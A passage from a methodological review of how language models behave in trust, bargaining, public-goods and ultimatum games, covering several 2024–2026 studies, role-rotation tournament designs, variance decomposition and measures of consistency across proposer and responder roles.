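Both players started with 12 points. The sender could pass 0, 4, 8 or 12 points. The receiver got three times that amount and could return any part of its total, including its own 12 points. When not told to be selfish or unselfish, all three models sent about half of their points in the one-round game, as people did.

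As receivers, the models were more generous than people, returning between 23% (Claude) and 32% (ChatGPT-4) of all their points, compared with 17% for the human sample. These percentages look low beside other trust-game results because the total includes the receiver's starting points. If a sender passes 8 points, the receiver holds 36. The sender then gets back about 6 points at the human rate, which is a loss, about 8 at Claude's rate, which is roughly break-even, and 11.5 at ChatGPT-4's rate. Testing only the sender role would not have revealed this difference between the models and people.

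The pattern changed when the same players met for six rounds. In the first round, Claude sent over 60% of its points, more than ChatGPT-4 or Bard. But Claude and Bard returned only 17% to 21%, less than people (34%) or ChatGPT-4 (51%).

People adjusted to their counterparts from round to round. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. The models without a persona did not adjust comparably. For example, Claude as receiver returned about 1 point more for each 10-point increase in the share sent, compared with 3 points for people.

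A major limitation is that each query had a model play against itself, 30 times in a row in the one-round version. The model produced both players' moves in a single conversation, so it knew about both roles, and the 30 games were not independent. Even so, its choices for the two roles weren't always consistent. When told to be selfish, Claude sent 66% in the first of six rounds but returned nothing as receiver, even though it chose the moves for both players. In a similar game that could end early, it sent only 18% when told to be selfish. Ou and colleagues conclude that the models' reactions to the rules and to other players were largely unstable. Running each role separately would show whether some of this instability came from generating many games at once.

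### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in four social dilemmas, games where everyone gains from cooperation but each player has a selfish reason to defect. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). Each was told to maximise its own total points.

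- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. They do best together by both naming 5, but each can gain by going slightly lower.
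- **Public goods game.** Three players can each put 1 point into a pool. The rules multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally, so everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- **Trust game.** The sender has already passed $1 and can pass another $4. The rules multiply the total by four, and the receiver either splits it equally or keeps it all.

Both players in the trust game choose at the same time, so the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has passed the extra $4. Sharing therefore can't be a response to trust in that round. The summary results also combine each model's sender and receiver payoffs into one figure, so they don't show whether a model cooperates equally in both roles.

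In single-shot play, all the models except GPT-4o defected consistently, in most cases every time. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time but contributed in only about a fifth of public goods games. Earlier work had linked defection to reasoning models, but Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected. The models were told to maximise their own points, which a selfish player does in these games by defecting, so the results don't show that they are uncooperative by default.

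Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of support for cooperation. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players change partners each round and see their new partner's past behaviour, and a fuller version also shows the behaviour of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them under a plan that everyone can see. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on each player's actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

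A contract can change the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma from defection to cooperation, whatever the other player does. Suppose anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting still earns 1.

In the next table, 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

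| Support | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% |

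Contracts worked best overall, but repetition worked best in the trust game. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. A receiver who always shares with a sender who always invests earns 10 points a round, or 50 in total. A receiver who keeps everything once gets 20 points, but if the sender then stops investing, it earns only 4 points in each of the four expected later rounds, for a total of 36. Even a selfish receiver therefore has a reason to share. A repeated trust game can show whether an agent sustains cooperation, but a single round is a better test of whether it repays trust when sharing won't earn it more points.

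The models' written reasoning fits this account. GPT-5.2 classified the reasons they gave and most often found self-interest and strategic calculation, and almost never a dislike of inequality. The models occasionally cited reciprocity in repeated games, but not in games with reputation. When partners changed, they even cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history.

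High total payoffs can also hide an unfair division. In public goods games with contracts, the group came close to full cooperation, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely, and Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times. They describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Evaluators testing for both cooperation and fairness should therefore report each player's earnings along with the total.

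### Punishment that lowers contributions

In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions to a public good. Bin Tareaf had groups of four copies of one model play ten rounds with and without that option. But final-round contributions were lower with punishment than without it in four of the nine open-weight models for which he could make the comparison. The largest difference was 53% of the 20-point starting sum.

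Contributions generally fell more among models that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Bin Tareaf concludes that the models understand that punishment is available, but that groups of them respond to it in the opposite way from people.

Part of the contrast may come from how much the groups contributed without punishment. Human contributions usually fall to a low level without it, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. In Bin Tareaf's tests without punishment, eight of eleven models were still contributing at least 78% of their points in the last round, and two of those contributed everything, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions much. But this ceiling doesn't explain a fall of 11 points, so punishment does seem to have disrupted cooperation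 in some groups.

The reason contributions fell may depend on whom the agents punished. The fall would be a sensible response if they punished generous players, but the wrong response if they punished players who had contributed little. An evaluator should therefore record each target's contribution beside the punishment it received, and test the punisher separately with a fixed set of contributions from both generous players and free riders.

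## Pairing agents and rotating roles

Suppose a seller's agent asks $100 for a product and, after negotiating, sells it to a buyer's agent for $60. The buyer's agent may have bargained well, or the seller's agent may give everyone a discount. An evaluator can't tell which from one game, because the price depends on both agents. The evaluator has to see the same seller's agent with other buyers' agents, and the same buyer's agent with other sellers' agents.

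Live pairing matters less in a one-round game. In the ultimatum game, the proposer makes its offer before the responder does anything, so the offer depends on the responder only through the prompt's description of that agent. If one agent always offers 30 points and another accepts 30 in 60% of runs, an evaluator can calculate from separate tests that the two would reach a deal 60% of the time, as long as the prompts describe the counterpart in the same way. Live pairings become necessary when agents exchange messages or several offers, because each agent's choices then depend on what the other has done.

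### Four ways to choose the counterpart

The table gives the number of games each design needs to test ten agents in both roles, with 20 games per pairing. In a round robin, every agent plays every other agent in both roles.

| Design | Pairings for n agents | Pairings for ten agents | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | n | 10 | 200 |
| Scripted counterpart, one script per role | 2n | 20 | 400 |
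| People | 2n | 20 | 400 |
| Round robin | n(n − 1) | 90 | 1,800 |

Self-play requires the fewest resources but gives the least information about each role. The two players' shares add up to 100%, so a single number describes the result for both roles. An agent that bargains hard in both roles and one that gives way in both can each produce an even split. Self-play also limits the offers a responder receives, as in Bin Tareaf's original responder test.

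A scripted counterpart follows the same rules with every agent, for example by lowering its price by $5 each round. Any difference in results then comes from the agents or from chance. However, an agent that does well against a patient script may do badly against a pushy one, so an evaluator needs more than one script. A simple script also can't give sensible replies to free text.

Playing against people is the most realistic test for an agent that will deal with customers. It is also expensive, because people differ and remember earlier games, so the test needs many participants. If each person plays only once, 400 games require 400 participants.

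A round robin needs the most pairings but fewer games per pairing, because each game provides information about two agents. With five games per pairing, ten agents play 450 games in total, and each agent still plays 45 in each role.

### Dividing the result between the roles

A round robin allows an evaluator to split the result of each game into five parts:

outcome = average + effect of the first role + effect of the second role + effect of the pairing + noise

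The following example uses invented numbers. Three agents, A, B and C, take turns holding $100 and asking for some of it. Each agent also plays against a copy of itself, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows how many dollars the holder gives away on average.

| | A asks | B asks | C asks | Holder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 12 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| B holds | 20 | 36 | 34 | 30 |
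| C holds | 46 | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| Requester's average | 26 | 30 | 34 | 30 |

The overall average transfer is $30. A gives away $10 on average as holder, so its holder effect is −$20. B gets $30 on average as requester, so its requester effect is $0. When B asks A for money, the predicted transfer is therefore $30 − $20 + $0 = $10. A actually gives B $4 on average, so the pairing effect is −$6. If A gives B $14 in one game, the $10 above their average is noise.

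Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. The holder effects are −20, 0 and 20, so their variance, the average of their squares, is 267. The requester effects are −4, 0 and 4, with a variance of 11, and the nine pairing effects have a variance of 16. If the results of individual games typically differ from their pairing's average by $10, the noise has a variance of 100. The holder's identity accounts for 68% of the total variance, the requester's for 3%, the pairing for 4% and noise for 25%. In practice, noise also distorts the averages, so researchers use estimates that correct for it. They need at least two games per pairing to distinguish a pairing effect from noise.

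These percentages describe differences among the agents in the tournament. If all three requesters were equally persuasive, the requester's share would be zero, even if persuasion caused every transfer.

#### Three models that buy and sell

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate wholesale contracts in 9,840 games. The buyer knew the demand for the product, but the seller didn't. The two exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit for the leading model from each of three providers. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the averages Liang and Xu report.

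| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

When Qwen3-Max played against a copy of itself, the buyer took 91% of the profit. The mixed pairings show that this happened because Qwen3-Max is both a strong buyer and a weak seller. As seller, it kept only 34% of the profit against GPT-5.2 and 21% against Gemini.

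Simple averages understate Qwen3-Max's strength as a buyer. Across the mixed pairings, Gemini averaged 67% as buyer and Qwen3-Max 60%. But Gemini's average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, and Qwen3-Max's does not. Qwen3-Max got 59% and Gemini 54% when buying from GPT-5.2, the only seller both faced in mixed pairings.

The formula avoids this mistake by estimating the buyer and seller effects together. When fitted to the six mixed pairings without a pairing effect, it predicts buyer shares in self-play of 41% for GPT-5.2 (actual 38%), 56% for Gemini (actual 54%) and 84% for Qwen3-Max (actual 91%). Most of Qwen3-Max's lopsided result therefore comes from how it plays each role rather than from playing a copy of itself.

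### Whether the holder or the requester decides

The largest use of this method to study role differences is a tournament in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026). One agent, the holder, starts with $100, and the other, the requester, asks it for money for a cause. The "receiver" in the title is the holder, which receives the request. Each agent can send up to ten messages. The requester may appeal to emotion or reason but may not threaten or deceive.

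Fifteen agents played 1,049 games. Thirteen were existing models, from Gemma 3 4B and Mistral Nemo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and two were models that the researchers had trained to persuade. Each agent played every other agent in both roles. A separate copy of Grok 4.1 Fast, which was also one of the fifteen agents, read the holder's replies and recorded how much money the holder committed. On 60 randomly chosen replies, its figures differed from those of human annotators by 22 cents on average.

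Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, and which agent requested it explained 2%. The particular pairing of agents explained another 3%, and almost all the rest was noise. Depending on the agent, holders gave away between 0% and 84% of their money on average, while requesters obtained between 9% and 32%.

Part of this gap comes from a few extreme agents. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave away less than 2% as holders, and the two models trained to persuade gave away 43% and 84%.

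| Agents included | Games | Explained by the holder | Explained by the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 47% | 2% |
| Without the three that gave almost nothing as holders | 839 | 41% | 3% |
| Without the two trained to persuade | 779 | 29% | 2% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22% | 4% |

The two agents that the researchers trained therefore account for much of the headline figure. Without them, the holder still matters more, but how much more is uncertain. The ratio of 22% to 4% is about five to one, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 8.9.

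The requester's small share might only mean that all the requesters wrote similar messages. Sadab and colleagues therefore had requesters appeal on behalf of one person in half the games and a group in the other half. Requesters named an individual in 80% of their messages when they appealed for one person and in 44% when they appealed for a group. Holders gave 20% of their money when the appeal was for one person and 22% when it was for a group, and a statistical test ruled out all but a small difference. This was only one change to the message, and a requester that could provide evidence or make a binding promise might have more influence.

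Holders that refused the first request most often generally lost the least (a rank correlation of −0.73 between refusals and losses). Holders whose first concession was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% for those whose first concession was more than $50. An evaluator can therefore get a rough ranking of holders from their first replies alone. Refusal rates from 20 games per agent predicted losses in the remaining games about as well as rates from 40.

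#### The instruction to keep the money

Every holder was told in its prompt that it had won $100 in a lottery and could donate or invest some of it, but should prioritise keeping as much as possible. Giving little therefore follows the instruction and is not evidence of unfairness. A holder that gives away a lot may be generous, easy to persuade or bad at following instructions. Some of the variance explained by the holder may come from differences in how strictly models follow the instruction.

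Sadab and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a neutral prompt that tells the holder to give what it considers reasonable, but didn't test one. An evaluator interested in fairness would need such a prompt, since the existing results mainly show how well an agent protects money when told to.

#### Training for each role

Sadab and colleagues also tested whether training for one role affects the other. They trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never refused a request. As holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% after it, with the same opponents and the same prompt.

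The training made the model much worse at keeping money and little or no better at obtaining it by persuasion. As requester, the trained model obtained 20% of the money, compared with 9% for the original. But the original's connection failed in 35 of its games as requester, and the researchers scored those games as zero. Without them, its average is about 18%. This result comes from only one model and one set of dialogues, and the researchers didn't try a set that included refusals.

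In a second experiment, they used distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of others. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B to hold money, using games in which Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave nothing away, and another to request it, using games in which two DeepSeek models succeeded.

Holder training reduced the share given away from 95% to 1%. Requester training raised the share obtained from two other small models by 24 percentage points, from 44% to 68% (95% interval for the gain, 9 to 40 points). An earlier run against a slightly different pair of holders gave a 15-point gain that wasn't statistically significant.

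The researchers then paired the original and distilled versions with each other. The table shows the share of the money the holder gave away.

| | Original requester | Distilled requester |
|---|---|---|
| Original holder | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Distilled holder | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Better persuasion gained almost nothing against the distilled holder. But the table can't show which kind of training is more powerful, because the original holder already gave away 90.6%, leaving the distilled requester less than 10 percentage points to gain. The holder's task is also easier to learn. The distilled holder kept all its money in 98% of games, so it could succeed by learning to refuse every request, while a requester has no equally simple rule.

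### Whether persuasive agents are hard to persuade

The tournament builds on an earlier one in *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), which introduced the game and tested eight models in January 2026: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 Next 80B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played every other model five times in each role, for 280 games in total. Sakhawat and Sadab gave each model separate ratings for persuading and resisting, based on the Elo system used to rank chess players.

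The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.33 (p = 0.42). GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting but fifth at persuading, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the best at persuading but fifth at resisting. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two abilities vary largely independently. But with eight models, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.8, so the results are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings' values instead of their ranks, was 0.63.

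All eight models had higher ratings for resisting than for persuading. Holders kept about 80% of the money on average, so the rating system rewarded whoever played that role. The higher ratings therefore don't mean that each model is better at resisting.

In the larger tournament, the correlation between an agent's success rates in the two roles was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was among the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as holder. With fifteen agents, the approximate interval for the correlation is −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The two tournaments aren't independent evidence, because they use the same game and four of the same models. They also measure success at obtaining and keeping money, so a correlation between the roles would not show that fairness in one role predicts fairness in the other.

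### What longer bargaining adds

When players can make several offers, an evaluator needs to measure both how they divide the value and how much of it they lose through delay. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) scored both in more than 80,000 games among thirteen models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested all 169 ordered pairings, including each model with itself, in three kinds of game: dividing a sum, negotiating a price and persuading a buyer that a product is good.

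In the division game, players take turns making offers, and delay usually makes the money worth less. Efficiency is the total value of the players' shares when they agree, as a fraction of the original sum. If money loses 10% of its value each round, an agreement in round three has an efficiency of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If p is one player's share of the money, the fairness score is:

fairness = 1 − 4(p − ½)²

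An even split has a fairness score of 1, an 80-20 split 0.64 and a 100-0 split 0. If the players never agree, efficiency is 0 but fairness is 1, because both get the same amount. Failed negotiations can therefore raise a pair's average fairness. A pair that always agrees on 80-20 averages 0.64, while a pair that agrees on 80-20 half the time and otherwise fails averages 0.82. An evaluator should therefore report the fairness of completed deals separately, together with the agreement rate.

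Shapira and colleagues' estimates only partly support their claim that longer games consistently improved both efficiency and fairness. In the division game, replacing a 12-round limit with a long, unannounced one raised efficiency by 3 to 4 percentage points and changed fairness by less than 1 point. In price negotiations, allowing ten rounds instead of one raised efficiency by 9 to 11 points, but fairness sometimes fell. When neither side knew how much the other valued the product, replacing the ten-round limit with the long, unannounced one lowered efficiency by about 4 points.

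Delay also reduced profits in Liang and Xu's self-play games. The models reached a deal 99% of the time and achieved 95% of the possible joint profit before any deduction for delay, but only 66% after it. They took an average of three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

#### First movers, buyers and sellers

Making the first offer had little effect in Liang and Xu's self-play games. Buyers got 54% of the profit when they made the first offer and 53% when the seller did. Whether buyers or sellers did better depended on the model provider. Buyers averaged 40% of the profit in games between OpenAI models, 50% between Google models and 70% between Alibaba's Qwen models.

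Shapira and colleagues compare each player's earnings with those of Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role. This shows how a player's relative performance changes between roles, but not which role earns more. In the division game, o3-mini did about 7 points worse than Gemini when moving first and 1 point better when moving second. Most other models stayed within about 2 points of Gemini in both roles.

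The 3,405 people who played against the models showed a much larger difference. They did 7 points better than Gemini when they made the first offer and 17 points worse when a model did. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the first offer, which influences what they later consider acceptable. The correlation between a model's first offer to a person and the model's final payoff was 0.63. The equivalent correlation for people's first offers to models was 0.18. In price negotiations, people did worse than Gemini in both roles, by 27 points as sellers and 15 as buyers.

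The best agent for a role may also depend on the counterpart. Mistral Large was the most successful first mover against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the division game, but ranked eleventh of thirteen as first mover overall. This could be a pairing effect, but the highest of thirteen averages can also be high by chance, so the result would need to be checked with new games.

### People and models in the same game

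Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people and models without having them play each other. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. Players took turns proposing a trade while the other two decided whether to accept, so everyone both proposed and responded, but there were no fixed buyers or sellers. The researchers then repeated the 144 games with groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a program written to maximise its own gains, giving each group the same starting chips and values as its human counterpart.

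The program created the most value, even though other players often rejected its proposals. GPT-4o created about as much as people did, and Gemini created less. Comparing only the totals would have hidden how differently GPT-4o and people traded. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other players rarely refused these offers.

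Every group contained only one type of player, so this design has the same weakness as self-play. The models' high acceptance rate may come from generous proposals, from responders that accept too easily, or from both. Qian and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by having GPT-4o respond to people's proposals and people respond to GPT-4o's.

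## Computing consistency across roles

An evaluator who has measured an agent's offers and its acceptance rate at each amount can calculate how consistent the agent is. Role-reversal, preference and rank consistency each need their own calculation.

### Role-reversal consistency

The simplest measure is the margin:

margin = offer − own threshold

An agent that offers 40 points and refuses anything below 30 has a margin of 10. An agent with a margin of zero or more would accept its own offer.

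The margin works well for a person who names one offer and one minimum. An agent's replies vary from run to run, so it is better to calculate how often it would accept its own offers:

own-offer acceptance rate = Σ q(s) × a(s)

Here q(s) is the probability that the agent offers s as proposer, a(s) is the probability that it accepts s as responder, and Σ is the sum over all the offers it makes.

| Offer | Probability of making it | Probability of accepting it | Product |
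|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.67 |

This agent would accept 67% of its own offers. The average margin makes the agent look more consistent than that. Its average offer is 38 points, and if its acceptance rate rises linearly between offers of 20 and 40 points, the rate reaches 50% at an offer of 32. The margin is then +6 points, even though 30% of the agent's offers are for 20 points, which it would usually refuse.

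Costa-Gomes and colleagues required a subject to accept their own offer every time, a rule that gets harder to pass as the number of runs grows. An agent that accepts its own offer 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing in ten runs and a 36% chance in twenty. The rate avoids this problem, and more runs make it more precise. If the evaluator collects 50 offers and tests each amount 20 times, the 67% in the example has a 95% interval of about 55% to 79%.

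The fixed schedule of offers must include the amounts the agent itself proposes, so the evaluator should collect the agent's offers first and then add them to the schedule.

#### Comparing own offers with other agents' offers

An agent that accepts everything has an own-offer acceptance rate of 100%, whether it offers 50 points or 1. The evaluator should therefore also calculate how often the agent accepts offers from other agents. The formula is the same, except that q(s) describes the other agents' offers.

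Suppose the others offer 20 points in 10% of runs, 40 in 30% and 50 in 60%. The agent in the example accepts 83% of these offers (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.83). The table compares it with three other invented agents.

| Agent | Accepts its own offers | Accepts others' offers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 67% | 83% | −16 points |
| Same acceptance rates, but always offers 50 | 100% | 83% | +17 points |
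| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A negative difference means that, by its own standards, the agent makes worse offers than it receives. Agents that behave in opposite ways can both have a difference of zero, so the evaluator has to report both rates as well. The difference also depends on the other agents. Stingier ones would make every agent in the test look better, so all agents need the same comparison group.

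### Role reversal in published results

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models for offers and, in separate runs, for the lowest share they would accept. They don't report margins, but subtracting each model's average threshold from its average offer gives its margin.

| Model | Average offer | Average threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | +7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | +11 |
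| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | +17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | +34 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | +16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | +32 |

All six models offer more than they demand on average. But these averages combine four pie sizes and four pairings of human and AI players. Araujo and Uhlig's regressions can be used to estimate the offer and threshold for each combination. The next table uses these estimates for a pie of $10. Each cell shows the offer minus the threshold, both as percentages of the pie.

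| Model | Plays for itself against an AI in both roles | Advises a person facing a person in both roles | Advises a human proposer, but is itself the AI responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9 − 0 = +9 | 2 − 0 = +2 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 − 19 = +31 | 0 − 35 = −35 | 0 − 12 = −12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 54 − 19 = +35 | – | 10 − 27 = −17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 − 2 = +90 | 1 − 7 = −6 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
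| Mistral 7B | 57 − 46 = +11 | 70 − 47 = +23 | 70 − 47 = +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 − 23 = +45 | 85 − 50 = +35 | – |

A dash means that missing terms in the published regression make the estimate unreliable. Fitted offers slightly below zero appear as 0. The regressions only approximate the models' answers, so a margin of a few points, such as Llama 3.3 70B's −6, is weak evidence of inconsistency.

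In the last column, DeepSeek and Gemma would both refuse the offers they recommend. DeepSeek advises a person to offer an AI about 10% of the pie, but when it is the AI responding to a person, it rejects anything below about 27%. Gemma advises offering almost nothing and rejects anything below about 12%.

This column doesn't isolate the effect of the role, however, because the principal changes too. The offer is advice to a person, while the threshold is what the model demands for itself. In the middle column, the model advises a person in both roles, and Gemma's inconsistency is larger. Gemma tells a proposer to offer nothing and a responder to demand about 35%. Two people dividing $10 who both followed this advice would never reach a deal. The gap shrinks as the amount grows, and at $10,000 the fitted offer is above the fitted threshold.

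#### What forgone earnings add

Araujo and Uhlig come close to a role-reversal test when they calculate how much of the proposer's possible earnings each model forgoes. When the responder is an AI, they assume it has the same acceptance threshold as the proposing model would have as responder, and they use that model's average threshold for each combination of pie size and players. A proposer that offers less than this forgoes everything. When the responder is human, they assume a threshold of 25%, so those results don't test role reversal.

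When DeepSeek advises a person who faces an AI, the forgone share is 100%, because the offers it recommends fall below its own average threshold. Gemma's forgone share in the same pairing is 86%, for two opposite reasons. With $10 to split, it recommends an offer that it would refuse, and with $10,000, it recommends giving most of the money away.

Forgone earnings are 96% both for GPT-5 mini when it advises a person facing an AI and for Llama 3.3 70B when it plays for itself against an AI. Llama gives away nearly the whole pie, although as responder it would accept about 28% on average. GPT-5 mini offers very little, and more than nine in ten of its offers fall below its own average threshold. Forgone earnings help in judging how much an agent costs its principal, but they can't replace the margin.

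GPT-5 mini's result also shows that an average threshold can mislead. Its margin in this pairing is slightly positive at $10, although nearly all its offers across the four pie sizes count as refused. Its thresholds average only 0.23% of the pie across all pairings, but their standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points. Since a threshold can't be negative, most must be close to zero, with a few much higher ones raising the average.

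Suppose an agent states a minimum acceptable offer of 0.1% in 99 runs and 50% in one. The average minimum is 0.6%, so comparing offers with the average would count an offer of 0.1% as refused, even though it meets the agent's stated minimum in 99% of runs. When the data consist of stated minimums, the evaluator should compare every offer with every minimum and report the share of pairs in which the offer meets or exceeds the minimum.

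#### Two models with the same offer

An agent's offer is weak evidence of whether it would accept the same offer as responder. In Bin Tareaf's results, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3-8B both offered 22% of the pie on average, but Gemma refused nearly every offer in the fixed schedule and Qwen accepted them all. Their own-offer acceptance rates would therefore be close to 0% for Gemma and 100% for Qwen.

Other models in the study had a threshold in the standard game, defined here as the highest offer a model refused. Qwen2.5-14B offered 40 and refused offers up to 33, so its margin (offer minus threshold) was +7. Qwen3-14B offered 50 and refused offers up to 25, a margin of +25.

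Mistral 7B appears to pass narrowly, with an average offer of 51 and a threshold of 50. But 50 was the highest offer in the schedule, so the test doesn't show whether Mistral would accept 51. Adding offers of 51, 55 and 60 would show whether it does.

### Preference consistency

To test whether one set of preferences explains an agent's choices in both roles, the evaluator estimates alpha from the agent's refusals and beta from a dictator game. The evaluator then uses both estimates to predict choices that were not used to make them, because almost any agent would pass without this step.

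The agent first has to understand the game. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) checked whether nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2.1, could calculate both players' payoffs. Three failed, and the researchers fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function only to the other six.

The choices also have to be orderly enough to fit a model of preferences to them. Blanco and colleagues left out 11 subjects who had no unique switching point in one of the two tasks. Similarly, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests which axioms of rational choice each language model satisfies before estimating the model's risk aversion.

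#### Estimating alpha

Alpha, the dislike of being behind, follows from the threshold. If t is the threshold as a share of the pie, rearranging the earlier formula gives:

α = t / (1 − 2t)

| Threshold | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 2.0 |
| 45% | 4.5 |
| 50% or more | no finite value |

If an agent refuses 25 points and accepts 30, its alpha is between 0.5 and 0.75. Near an even split, small errors in the threshold have large effects on alpha. For example, moving the threshold from 40 to 45 points more than doubles alpha. Llama 2 13B refused every offer in Ross and colleagues' test, and its alpha was too large for their chart. An evaluator should report the threshold beside alpha so that readers can see how large the behavioural difference is.

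Many agents have an acceptance rate that rises gradually. A logit function can describe this:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−λU))

U is the Fehr-Schmidt utility of accepting, with the pie set to 1 and the utility of refusing set to 0. Lambda (λ) measures how closely choices follow utility. With an alpha of 0.75 and a lambda of 10, the agent accepts an offer of 20 points 8% of the time, 30 points 50% of the time and 40 points 92% of the time.

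The evaluator should fit the function to each agent separately, because a good fit to pooled data doesn't show that each agent has stable preferences. Blanco and colleagues fitted a similar model to all their subjects together and found that alpha, beta and the parameter for decision errors all differed significantly from zero. Yet the same individuals' choices in different games were only weakly related.

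#### Estimating beta

Beta, the dislike of being ahead, should be estimated from a game in which the other player can't refuse the offer. The ordinary dictator game gives only a rough estimate, because a gift of half fits a beta of 0.55 as well as one of 0.95.

Blanco and colleagues' modified dictator game, with its choice between keeping the whole pie and an equal payment to both players, gives a more precise value. Keeping everything has a utility of 1 − β, and an equal payment of x to each has a utility of x. At the payment where the agent switches:

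β = 1 − x

If the pie is £20 and the agent switches to the equal outcome once each player would get £12, x is 0.6 and beta is 0.4. An agent that switches only at £18 has a beta of 0.1.

#### Predicting new choices

Suppose an agent has a threshold of 30% and switches at £12, so its alpha is 0.75 and its beta is 0.4. The next table compares the predictions for this agent in four further choices with those for a payoff maximiser.

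| New choice | Prediction for α = 0.75, β = 0.4 | Prediction for a payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictator game with 100 points | gives 0 | gives 0 |
| Impunity game, offer of 10 points | accepts | accepts |
| Responder with a guaranteed 20 points after refusing | refuses offers below 35 | refuses offers below 20 |
| Second mover after cooperation: £14 each, or £17 for itself and £7 for the other | cooperates | defects |

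The prediction in the third row uses both parameters. Refusing leaves the agent with 20 points and the proposer with nothing, an outcome worth 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12 to the agent. The agent therefore accepts an offer of 35, which is worth 35 − 0.75 × 30 = 12.5, but refuses 34, which is worth 10. An agent that had only memorised its 30-point threshold would accept 34.

The first two rows are poor tests, because the payoff maximiser makes the same choices. If an evaluator included many such decisions, the estimates could predict 90% of an agent's choices without giving any evidence of inequality aversion. The evaluator should report the percentage that a payoff-maximising model would predict correctly, and focus mainly on decisions where the two predictions differ.

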